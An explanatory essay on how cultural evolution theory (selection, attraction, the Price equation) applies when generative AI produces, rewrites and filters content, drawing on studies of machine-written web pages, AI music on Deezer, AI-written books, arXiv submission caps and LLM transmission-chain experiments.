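# Selection Pressures on Culture When Machines Produce Most Content

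## How culture evolves, and what changes when machines produce it

Researchers who study cultural evolution use the word culture for everything people learn from one another: languages, beliefs, recipes, jokes, tunes, ways of dressing and arguing. Some of these things spread and others die out, and the ones that spread often change along the way. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of producing and copying them. Generative AI systems, programs that write text or make images, music and video on request, now do part of both. They produce new versions of almost anything at very little cost, rework what people give them, and are trained on what people have written, kept and rated. Researchers who study selection pressures on culture ask which ideas, styles and stories become common under these conditions, and why.

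In *Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2024) traces the field to linguists who, before Darwin published *The Origin of Species*, described languages as branching like species. Darwin later argued that selection favours some words over others. Books by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985) added the mathematics. Their basic unit is the cultural variant, one version of something people pass on socially, such as a phrase, a belief, a tune or an image style.

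### Variation, transmission and selection

Variation means that different versions exist side by side. One family puts sugar in its tomato sauce and the family next door does not. New versions arise by accident, by deliberate tinkering, and by combining old ones.

Transmission is the passing of a variant from one person to another, and how faithful it is depends on what the learner wants. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, contrast a child learning to tie her shoes, who does best to copy the knot exactly, with an experienced cook, who adjusts a new recipe to his own taste from the start. Habits also change faster across a population when people pick them up from their peers than when they pass only from parent to child.

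Selection occurs when some variants become more common because people copy them more often than others. People copy the prestigious (a celebrity's haircut) and the majority (which side of the escalator to stand on), and they more readily copy certain kinds of content, such as gossip or anything that stirs emotion. A variant's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves in the next round, which need not depend on how many children the people who adopt it have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* gives the example of nineteenth-century Italian women, whose average number of children fell from about five to two. Natural selection can hardly explain a shift toward fewer offspring, but a habit of having small families can spread from person to person.

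### Two explanations of cultural change

Researchers in Boyd and Richerson's tradition explain cultural change mainly by selection. People copy fairly accurately, small errors and experiments supply new variants, and choices about whom and what to copy determine which variants spread. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) describes a historical analysis of the sound holes in violins and their ancestors, which changed from round openings in the tenth century to the modern f-shape in the eighteenth, greatly increasing acoustic power. Each generation's changes were small enough to have been slips of the craftsman's hand. Makers seem to have copied the instruments that happened to sound better, without knowing why they did. Two early nineteenth-century makers tried to design better violins from scientific principles, but the results sounded worse and nobody copied them.

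The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed a different explanation called attraction, in which copying itself alters variants in a consistent direction. On this view, people usually rebuild what they saw or heard from partial evidence, using their own knowledge and habits of mind, rather than copying it exactly. For example, a student taking notes in a lecture will silently correct the lecturer's spelling mistake. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that culture travels mainly through activities such as argument, communication and selective trust, whose purpose may not be faithful reproduction. If many people's rebuilding changes variants in the same direction, repeated copying moves them from many starting points toward a common form, called an attractor.

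Claidière and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of the word "data", a borrowing from Latin that some English speakers pronounce "dar-ta" and others "day-ta". In the model, each pronunciation is equally good at producing more of itself. But people who hear "dar-ta" often end up saying "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better, and the reverse seldom happens. "Day-ta" starts at one in a thousand uses and reaches 86% after 40 steps.

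Blood-letting arose as a medical treatment in many separate societies. It does not work, so it must have spread for some other reason, possibly because the idea is intuitive. Mesoudi reports experiments in which stories about blood-letting survived retelling better than matched stories about other treatments, and in which descriptions of an accidental cut turned into stories about a cure.

The two explanations are compatible, and the same taste can contribute to both. Eriksson and Coultas (2014) measured separately which urban legends people chose to read and how people altered them when retelling them, and disgusting content had an advantage at both stages. In Mesoudi's simulations, selection worked faster in larger populations because there was more variety to choose from, but population size did not affect how fast biased copying shifted the average. Which process dominates probably varies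 by domain. Mesoudi expects selection to matter most where good solutions are hard to see, as in complex technology, and biased copying to matter most where people would easily arrive at the favoured form alone, as in folk tales or folk medicine.

Some of the disputes arise because researchers define "attraction" differently. Claidière and colleagues use it for every process that makes a type more common, which makes selection a special case of attraction. The narrower meaning, consistent alteration during copying, is the useful one for measuring selection and attraction separately.

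### The Price equation

George Price, an American who worked on genetics in London, published in 1970 an equation that does exactly this separation. Take a set of variants and some trait z that one can measure on each, such as the length of a song or the anger in a headline. Let w be a variant's fitness, here simply the number of copies it left, and Δz the difference between a variant's own trait and the average trait of its copies. A bar marks an average over the whole set. Then

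Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The change in the average trait is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, divided by mean fitness. It is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the trait makes no difference. The transmission term, which includes the effect of attraction, is the average change made in copying, with variants weighted by their number of copies, divided by mean fitness. It is zero if copies are faithful or if their errors cancel out.

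Suppose that half of all headlines are angry and half are calm, and that people copy angry ones 1.5 times for every copy of a calm one. Suppose also that a machine then rewrites the copies and calms 20% of the angry ones, leaving the calm ones as they are. Out of 100 headlines:

| Stage | Angry | Calm | Angry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After copying | 75 | 50 | 60% |
| After machine rewriting | 60 | 65 | 48% |

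In the equation, an angry headline has z = 1 and a calm one has z = 0, so the average of z is the angry share. Mean fitness is (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25. The covariance is the average of w times z, which is 0.75, minus the product of the two averages, 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. Dividing the difference, 0.125, by mean fitness gives 0.10, so selection raises the angry share by ten percentage points. Copies of an angry headline average 0.2 lower on z, so the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.5 × (−0.2)/1.25 = −0.12, which lowers the share by twelve points. The sum is −0.02, and the angry share ends at 48%.

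So anger declines even though readers prefer to copy it. Someone who saw only the first and last figures, 50% and 48%, might conclude that readers had developed a slight preference for calm, and so get the direction of selection wrong.

The equation covers a single round and cannot be used to predict the next, since both rates could change. If they stay fixed, the share of angry headlines falls to about 46% in the second round and eventually settles at 40%. A lower starting share would rise to the same level. Without any rewriting, angry headlines would eventually replace all the others. If the machine calmed a third or more of the angry copies, they would die out, even though readers still favoured them as much as before.

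The direction of a cultural trend is weak evidence of its cause. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, illustrated this with simulated populations of 1,000 singers, in which each newcomer learned from five singers of the previous generation. Over 20 generations, songs became simpler and more repetitive in all three scenarios, and the curves looked almost identical. In the first, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, they preferred singers with complicated songs, but the forgetting outweighed this preference.

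Experiments can separate the effects of selection and copying. Nettle cites one in which the public chose among computer-generated tunes without anyone retelling them, so only selection could act. In a transmission chain, each participant reworks the previous participant's output. Every version has exactly one successor, which rules out selection, so any change must come from copying. The two effects are harder to separate outside the laboratory. Mesoudi warns that the transmission term also includes other influences, such as a change in the environment between rounds, so it equals biased copying only under fairly strict conditions.

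### How a language model learns what to write

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model therefore learns frequent patterns in the collection much more strongly than rare ones, some of which it doesn't learn at all.

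To write, the program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature can adjust these probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Lower temperatures make likely tokens even more likely, so unusual wordings appear less often than they would at 1.

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. The next phase, post-training, is meant to make it helpful and safe. Developers usually begin by training the model on examples of good answers. Then, in a widely used method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher,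 with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. Some developers have an AI system compare the answers instead, using a written list of principles. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of whether the answer works.

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, compare the human-feedback step to a student who offers many solutions and a teacher who picks the best. The mathematics supports the comparison with selection. In the standard version of the method, ideal training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the old probabilities. The factor exp(r/β) corresponds to fitness. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward higher by 0.4β, its share rises from 50%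 to 60%, as the share of angry headlines did after copying. Real training only approximates this ideal.

Once training ends, the result of that selection affects culture through attraction. When a person asks a chatbot to improve a draft, the revision leans toward what the model has learned to produce. If thousands of people do so, their drafts all shift in similar directions. The theory does not restrict attraction to human minds. Acerbi and Mesoudi stress in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015) that the factors behind it need not be psychological, and experiments with repeated machine rewriting have begun to measure such pulls. The raters' choices during post-training can thus later bias copying among people who never saw the comparisons.

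Developers also train later models on newer text, which includes the output of earlier models. Which of those outputs are included depends partly on curation, people's choices about what to keep, post or share.

### Machines in all three processes

Brinkmann and colleagues gave the first broad statement that machines now act on variation, transmission and selection at once. Their example of variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that the program estimated a one in 10,000 chance of a human choosing it. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games and partly by playing against itself, and self-play led it to moves outside the human repertoire. AlphaGo also improved human play. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose abruptly.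 Players adopted some of the program's moves and began to find others that neither humans nor AlphaGo had played before.

Brinkmann and colleagues give chatbots as an example of how machines transmit culture, since people consult them much as they would a teacher or a reference book. Chatbots can preserve knowledge that might otherwise be lost, and developers have used language models to help revive endangered languages. Chatbots can also erode culture. Models handle languages and communities poorly when little text about them exists, and if a writer from such a community uses one as a copy-editor, it may remove local features from their prose.

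Recommender systems, the programs that determine which posts, songs or products a user sees, are an example of selection by machines. They add no cultural variants, but they change which ones people see and can therefore copy. When Twitter began suggesting accounts to follow, the accounts that were already the most popular gained a disproportionate share of new followers. People also select machines, by choosing among chatbots and by giving ratings that developers use to shape them.

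The Go and Twitter results are observations, but the larger claim that machines are transforming cultural evolution was an argument in 2023, and Brinkmann and colleagues labelled their own table of likely effects "tentative conjectures". Researchers have since widely adopted the scheme. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, use it to describe AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture, and treat training on human feedback as cultural selection acting on machines. Researchers disagree about where these changes lead. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) predicts new evolutionary dynamics rather than just faster versions of the old ones. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) raises the nearly opposite possibility that models could hold culture in place by learning present-day norms and biases, reproducing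 them worldwide and so shaping the text from which their successors learn.

### The objection to a Darwinian template

Nettle, who uses the Price equation, is among those who doubt that culture evolves in a sense close enough to Darwin's for his vocabulary to help. In biology, the equation's transmission term is usually near zero, because DNA copies itself accurately and mutations are random with respect to usefulness. That leaves selection as the only plausible source of design. In culture, the transmission term is almost never zero, and transmission chains produce regular grammar, musical rhythm and other orderly features without selection. Nettle argues that people who start from the analogy with genes are too quick to explain trends by selection.

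A deeper difficulty is that fitness is a count of descendants, so measuring it requires knowing who descends from whom. Nettle imagines two colleagues who pass a theory back and forth, each revising it in response to the other's comments. Both influence the result, but neither is the ancestor. Treating drafts, rather than people, as parents and offspring removes this circularity, because a later draft cannot affect an earlier one. But Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that "if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all", and a song may owe something to hundreds of earlier songs, a film and street noise.

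Lewens, in *Cultural selection* (2024), adds a case in which even a clear line of influence misleads. Shy Simon invents an excellent gadget that nobody notices. Outgoing Oswald shows everyone a bad one, and the onlookers, sure they can do better, each build something just like Simon's. Oswald has enormous fitness if we count influence, though no one kept any feature of his design. In the equation, this would appear as strong selection for the bad gadget and an even stronger bias in copying, which is formally correct but explains very little.

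Mesoudi replies that whether the process is Darwinian depends on how one defines the word, and that looking only at how individuals transform what they learn would hide the effects of population size and of separate traditions. Nettle also concedes that population models of culture can yield valid insights even when they rest on idealizations that researchers later abandon. In *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), he had already distinguished cultural evolutionary thinking, the study of how individual learning adds up across a population over time, from the narrower doctrine that cultural change is Darwinian selection. The equation requires only the former and links that someone can trace.

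In machine-made content, some of those links are much easier to trace than others. A platform's records connect a repost to its original, and a person who has a chatbot rewrite a headline has both versions, so researchers can measure copying rates and alterations separately. A paragraph that a model composes from scratch is close to Godfrey-Smith's limit, because a vast number of passages shaped the model's parameters and none of them is the paragraph's parent in any useful sense. Where separate measurements are possible, they also help in deciding what to change. A platform that wanted fewer angry headlines could change its ranking to reduce the copying advantage of 1.5, while the maker of the rewriting tool controls the 20%, and no one can tell from the final share of 48% alone how much each contributed.

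## How much machines publish, and how much of it people see

Someone who expects a work to earn five cents will make it if it costs one cent, but not if it costs $50. The time needed to write a novel or record a song used to be worth far more than that, so people rarely made works for sale that they expected almost nobody to want. Once a machine can make a work for one cent, a million works that earn five cents each bring in $50,000 and cost $10,000 to make, and the maker doesn't have to think any of them is good.

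Some people already use chatbots to publish books in bulk. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a man with 445 books on sale at Amazon, all written by OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some have never sold a copy, and he tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows. A romance writer who used chatbots to publish 200 novels in a year, under 21 pen names, reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per title. Sales that low would pay poorly for months of writing, but perhaps not for the two days each title took on average.

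People have no more hours in the day to read, watch or listen than before. If a work has to be noticed before anyone copies it, and the number of works grows faster than the attention available, the average number of copies per work must fall. An influx of machine-made works can also change the mix of what exists without any selection or biased copying, because these works often have no traceable parent. For example, adding 100 calm machine-written headlines to 50 angry and 50 calm ones cuts the angry share from 50% to 25%. If nobody reads the additions, though, half of the headlines people read are still angry. We can therefore learn little about culture from how much published work is machine-made unless we also know how much of what people read, watch or hear is machine-made.

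### How much of the web is machine-written

Most estimates of how much online text is machine-written use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit updates about once a month. Researchers sample pages and run them through a detector, a program that looks for statistical traces of machine writing. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) did this for the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used 5.1 million pages in many languages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. He and Govindan (2026) classified whole sites in *DeGenTWeb*, and Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only articles. Their estimates of the machine-written share range from a tenth to a half.

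| Source | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| He and Govindan | English sites made up mostly of machine text, January–July 2026 | 21% |
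| Graphite | New English articles, January–March 2026 | 50% |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the age of the pages counted. The archive can include a page from 2015 if it is still online, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Counting only newer pages raises the share, but Pew Research Center could find a date for only 10% to 15% of pages. Those pages are not a random sample, so the 35% describes only new pages that could be dated.

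Graphite, a marketing agency, found that AI wrote most of the text in 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and in 48% after two years. The share then stayed near 50% from early 2025 to early 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* interpreted this as a limit to machine writing, at least for now, and Graphite suspects that publishers held back because such articles do badly in search. Across the whole web, however, Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 and by 8.1 afterward. Both findings can be right, because if half of new articles are machine-written, they will raise the share among all pages as long as that share is below half. But this effect alone would weaken as the share rose, so the acceleration probably came from other kinds of pages, from owners rewriting old pages, or from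 new pages replacing old ones faster.

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, because both teams ran the same open detector on the same archive. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, corrected for errors and left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text. They also set the shared detector to flag more readily. At that setting, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any machine text, compared with about 1% in the Pew study. A stricter setting misses more machine text, and even the looser setting caught only about 72% of fully machine-written English text in benchmark tests. If Pew's setting did as well, its 10% would correspond to a true share of about 13%. For the true share to be 33%, Pew's setting would have to catch fewer than three in ten AI pages, yet Pew got similar totals from the same developer's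 commercial detector. Nobody has reconciled the two studies. The true figure probably lies between their estimates, both of which are well below half.

False alarms matter most when machine text is rare. He and Govindan imagine a web on which 5% of sites are machine-written and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 sites, it would flag the 50 machine-written ones and nine or ten human ones, so about a sixth of the flagged sites would be false alarms. Judging each site on 15 pages cut their false alarm rate to 0.12%. One remaining error was a site that hosts the Bible, because detectors tend to mistake text that language models have memorized for text they wrote. Their detector also misses much of what the newest models write, so 21% is a lower bound. The evidence is weaker for languages other than English. The open detector caught only 36% of non-English machine text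 in tests, and Visokay and colleagues had to apply one correction to dozens of languages to get their figure of 17% for non-English pages.

AI text is most common on the sites that are least linked to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which estimates how much time a reader following links at random would spend on each. On the few hundred top-ranked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. The share was 27.5% on the lowest-ranked 90% of sites, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. A reader following links at random would therefore see AI text less often than the overall figure of 24% suggests, although real readers also arrive through searches, feeds and chatbots. AI text was also more common on .com pages (29.5%) than on .edu and .gov pages (about 6%). Pew found the same pattern at lower levels,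 with roughly 9% for .com and 1% for .edu and .gov.

So most of the web is not yet machine-made, even if about half of its new articles are.

### Uploads and listening on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer uses its own detector to identify AI-generated music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement from October, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, meaning they came from bots or other manipulation. If that rate still holds, people's own listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

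The fraud exploits how streaming services pay. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several others divide a pool of royalties according to each artist's share of total streams. Someone who controls enough bots can collect part of the pool with music that no person has heard, and because tracks are cheap to make, it is easy to spread the plays over enough of them to avoid notice. These tracks don't need to appeal to listeners. Deezer withholds royalties for streams it identifies as fraudulent, but a producer whose tracks cost almost nothing loses little by trying.

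Dividing the two percentages would understate the fitness of AI tracks, putting it at a few hundredths of human tracks' fitness, because the uploads are new while the streams cover the entire catalogue, including decades of established favourites. Most new human songs attract few listeners too. If only a tenth of listening went to tracks uploaded since 2025, 2% of all streams would be 20% of the listening to new music. That would still be less than the AI share of uploads, but much closer to it.

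Deezer also removes the AI-generated tracks it detects from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, more than 42 million of them between January 2025 and August 2026. This is partly why people listen to them so little. Deezer has not published a fair test, which would compare human and AI tracks of the same age that had equal chances of being recommended, and would exclude bot plays. Its figures cover only fully generated tracks that its detection tool can recognize, and it sells that tool to others.

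Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer in October 2026 with playlists they had built elsewhere, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in those playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. So people do save some AI tracks, often probably without knowing what they are. This is limited evidence, though, because a single track was enough for someone to be counted. If a typical newcomer had 1,000 saved tracks and AI music were scattered among them at random, one AI track in about 1,200 would produce the 57%.

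Some machine-made songs do find an audience. Michigan Public mentions Xania Monet, an invented singer. Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet, creates Monet's R&B songs from her own words with the music generator Suno. Monet has appeared on the Billboard charts and reportedly has a multimillion-dollar record deal.

### Quantity and quality in books and images

Books allow a fairer comparison, since researchers can follow each title for the same period after publication. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, ran their full texts through an AI-text detector, and matched them to Amazon sales up to 90 days after release. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of titles but 12.1% of sales, while those with none made up 62.9% of titles and 71.7% of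 sales. The average AI-heavy novel therefore sold a little over half as many copies as the average novel without AI text. None of the books disclosed whether AI had helped write them, so the gap can't be explained by buyers avoiding an AI label.

AI-heavy novels' share of the sample's sales also rose, from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% in spring 2026. These novels made up 31% of the latest new entrants to the top 25 in their genres.

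Much of the gap in readership between books with and without AI text may come from who uses the tools. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, checked more than 50,000 e-books of all kinds and found AI text in 30% of 2023 releases and more than 60% during 2025. These books attracted fewer reader ratings, which they use to measure readership. But inexperienced authors, and authors whose earlier books had done poorly, were more likely to adopt AI. When they compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained.

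Publishing many more books can leave readers better off even if the average book is worse, because nobody knows in advance which books will turn out well, and more attempts mean more successes. For example, if quality follows a bell curve, releases in a genre triple from 1,000 to 3,000, and average quality drops by 0.3 standard deviations, the hundredth-best book rises from about 1.3 standard deviations above the old average to about 1.5. It is now better than 2,900 other books instead of 900. The very best book is about as good as before, because the gain from extra attempts only offsets the drop in average quality.

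*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of Reimers and Waldfogel's research, reports that monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025. Average quality fell, but books outside the top 100 in each category and month were better than books of the same rank had been. The top 100 showed no significant improvement. In the May 2026 version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books had raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025, which is small compared with the tripling of output. Their latest abstract, for *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, says only that the gain was modest.

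Part of that gain may come at the expense of authors who don't use AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared novels released in 2023 and 2025 over the same period after release. Among books without AI text, revenue per selling title fell in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived last and was least common, and revenue per title rose 35%. This fits the idea that cheap books dilute the market, though other differences between genres could explain it. They also found that the number of titles selling rose 19-fold while revenue rose ninefold, but this is weaker evidence. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so the number of titles had to grow from almost nothing, and older titles usually sell less each year whatever the competition. Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors were still releasing as many non-AI books as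 before. The two findings are compatible, since an author can keep publishing and earn less from each book.

Stock photography, where businesses buy ready-made pictures, offers better evidence of cause and effect. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large platform that began accepting AI images in December 2022 but excluded them from some categories for legal reasons, including pictures involving brand names. Those categories served as a comparison group. In the categories that allowed AI images, monthly production rose 78% and sales rose 39%, so each image was less likely to sell. The number of artists working without AI fell by 23%, and AI images almost entirely took over some niche subjects. Buyers chose AI images even though the platform labelled them. But this market had fixed prices and human reviewers who rejected redundant or low-quality submissions.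 Without that review, the extra images might have made searching harder and discouraged buyers.

### Caps, labels and exclusion

If AI removes the effort that used to hold back weak work, a platform can partly replace that check by limiting submissions. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026) wrote in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there had once been a "practical limit" to how fast anyone could produce papers, and that AI had put it in doubt. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, but only two more years to nearly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and volunteer moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets that month.

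Under the cap, each paper uses one of its author's two monthly places, however little work it took to write. Rejected papers count too, so a careless submission can take the place of a good one. Avasthi (2026) objects that the volunteers' available time now determines how much science enters the record, when researchers using AI and automated laboratories can legitimately get from question to result in days. The doubling could reflect faster research or padding, so it doesn't settle the dispute. A rule aimed at quality avoids Avasthi's objection, but someone has to check the papers. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension from arXiv if their papers contain unchecked machine output, such as references to papers that do not exist.

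Labels leave the decision to the audience. In Deezer's November survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on both fully generated and AI-assisted music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully generated music. People seem to need the labels, since 97% of respondents in the previous year's survey could not tell two AI songs from a human one in a blind test. Listeners who prefer music made by people cannot act on that preference if they don't know which music that is, so unlabelled AI tracks escape any selection against their origin. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text but does not share the disclosure with buyers.

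Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them available, but excludes them from recommendations. It plans to let users remove them from search results too by the end of 2026. Under these rules, AI tracks' share of daily uploads has kept rising, from about 44% in the spring to more than half on peak days by October. Exclusion makes each track less likely to be heard, but when another track costs almost nothing to make, uploading it can be worthwhile even if its chance of being heard is very small.

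## What repeated machine rewriting does to content

Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph may not notice that it comes back slightly more cheerful. Suppose each rewrite closes 5% of the remaining gap between the text's tone and a fixed target tone. A single shift is easy to miss because two rewrites of the same text also differ at random. After 50 successive rewrites, however, less than 8% of the original gap remains (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). The shifts toward the target accumulate, while the random differences partly cancel out.

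Transmission chains, which rule out selection, reveal biases of this kind. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the first ones in 1932, using people who retold stories. Researchers now run the same experiment with language models in place of people.

### Texts rewritten 50 times

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, 2024) started with 20 human-written texts: five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. They gave each text to six language models and, in separate chains, asked them to rephrase it without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. In each chain, the model's output went to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, for 50 steps. They ran five chains for each combination of text, model and instruction, or 1,800 in total.

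One starting text was an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. It closed by calling that person an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, it had become a polite note that ended the friendship but still complained of arrogance and insincerity. The "take inspiration" chain finished with a paragraph about the value of authentic relationships, and the "continue" chain with a farewell to a dead friend.

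Perez and colleagues used software to score four properties of every text. Toxicity is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the emotional tone of the words. Difficulty approximates the years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters. For each model, instruction and property, they then fitted a straight line across the chains:

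final value = I + s × initial value

The slope s is the fraction of an initial difference that survives 50 rewritings. If s is 0, the starting text has no influence on the average result. To find the attractor, the point the texts move toward, Perez and colleagues treat the end of one chain as the start of another and apply the line again. A text at the attractor stays there, so the attractor's position l satisfies l = I + s × l, where I is the line's intercept. This gives l = I/(1 − s). Each further 50 rewritings multiply the remaining distance to l by s, and the strength of the attractor is 1 − s.

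For example, if I = 0.18 and s = 0.1, the attractor lies at 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 and has a strength of 0.9. A text that starts at 0.9 ends the first chain at 0.27 and would end a second one at about 0.21. A text that starts at 0 ends the first chain at 0.18 and would end a second one at about 0.20. If the change is spread evenly over the 50 steps, each rewriting covers about 4.5% of the remaining distance to the attractor.

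Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. This criterion is weak, because even a slope of 0.95 would meet it, so the strengths are more informative. "Continue" produced the strongest attraction and "rephrase" the weakest, a gap of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Part of this gap comes from the design, because each model passed on only its new text, so a "continue" chain lost the original after the first step. But in a follow-up with one model, Perez and colleagues kept the instruction the same and varied only how much change it allowed, from "very minor" to "radical". Allowing more change again produced stronger attraction, except for length.

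Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors, and it quickly fell to almost zero. Positivity kept most of its initial spread under "rephrase" and rose under the other two instructions. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini lengthened them. With two of the models, positivity ended up in two separate clusters, so a single attractor estimated from a straight-line fit may lie at a value that few texts have.

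The first output was often a poor guide to later ones. The texts' difficulty hardly changed after one rewriting but changed greatly over many. When the models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than those of Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not weaken the attractors under any instruction and strengthened them under the two stricter ones, perhaps because the outputs then depended less on the original text.

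All six models date from 2023 and 2024. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, arguably the most capable, had weaker attractors than three of the others. Attractors may be weaker still in current models, but two cases are too few to establish a trend. Newer studies confirm that chains settle, but they don't measure the same properties. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that if a model always picks the likeliest next token, repeated rewriting typically ends in one fixed text or a short cycle of texts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to pass a message on "as accurately as possible", as an earlier experiment did, may make them look more faithful than they would be without that instruction.

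### Keeping the bad news and losing the insults

Psychologists have found that people retelling a story keep some kinds of detail better than others. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested ChatGPT on material from five such studies. They had it summarize a text and then summarize its own summary, usually for three steps, and repeated this chain five times per experiment. In all five experiments, ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had.

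| What ChatGPT kept more of | Compared with | Difference in share kept (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Social information, such as an affair | Non-social information, such as the weather | 32 |
| Threats, such as shoes that can cause sprained ankles | Other negative or neutral product information | 52 |
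| Negative, social or biologically strange details in invented myths | Other details | 8 |

ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively, such as when a man takes an old woman's bag and could be either helping or robbing her. People have these biases partly because it was once useful to notice dangers and know about their neighbours. A language model has no such history, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that it acquires the biases from its training text, which is full of things people found worth repeating.

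In the original study, people at first kept more of the details that contradicted gender stereotypes and lost them only later in the chain, whereas ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first summary. Most of the change came in that first summary, so summarising a story once is enough to introduce the bias. The experiments used one early version of ChatGPT, one instruction and very few stories, so the results may not apply to later models.

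This counts as attraction if we treat the whole story as the variant, because each version has one successor and the summaries change it in a consistent direction. It counts as selection if we treat each detail as the variant, because threats are copied more often than neutral facts.

These results and the fall in toxicity that Perez and colleagues found can both be true, because toxicity is mainly about how something is said, while the biases that Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured concern which facts are kept. "The shoes can sprain your ankle" is bad news without being rude, and the rephrased Vietnam letter lost its insults but kept its accusations. A summary can also contain fewer negative details than the original but keep a larger share of them than of the positive ones. If a story has ten good and ten bad events, and the summary keeps three good and five bad, the number of bad events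 halves, but they now make up five of the eight events.

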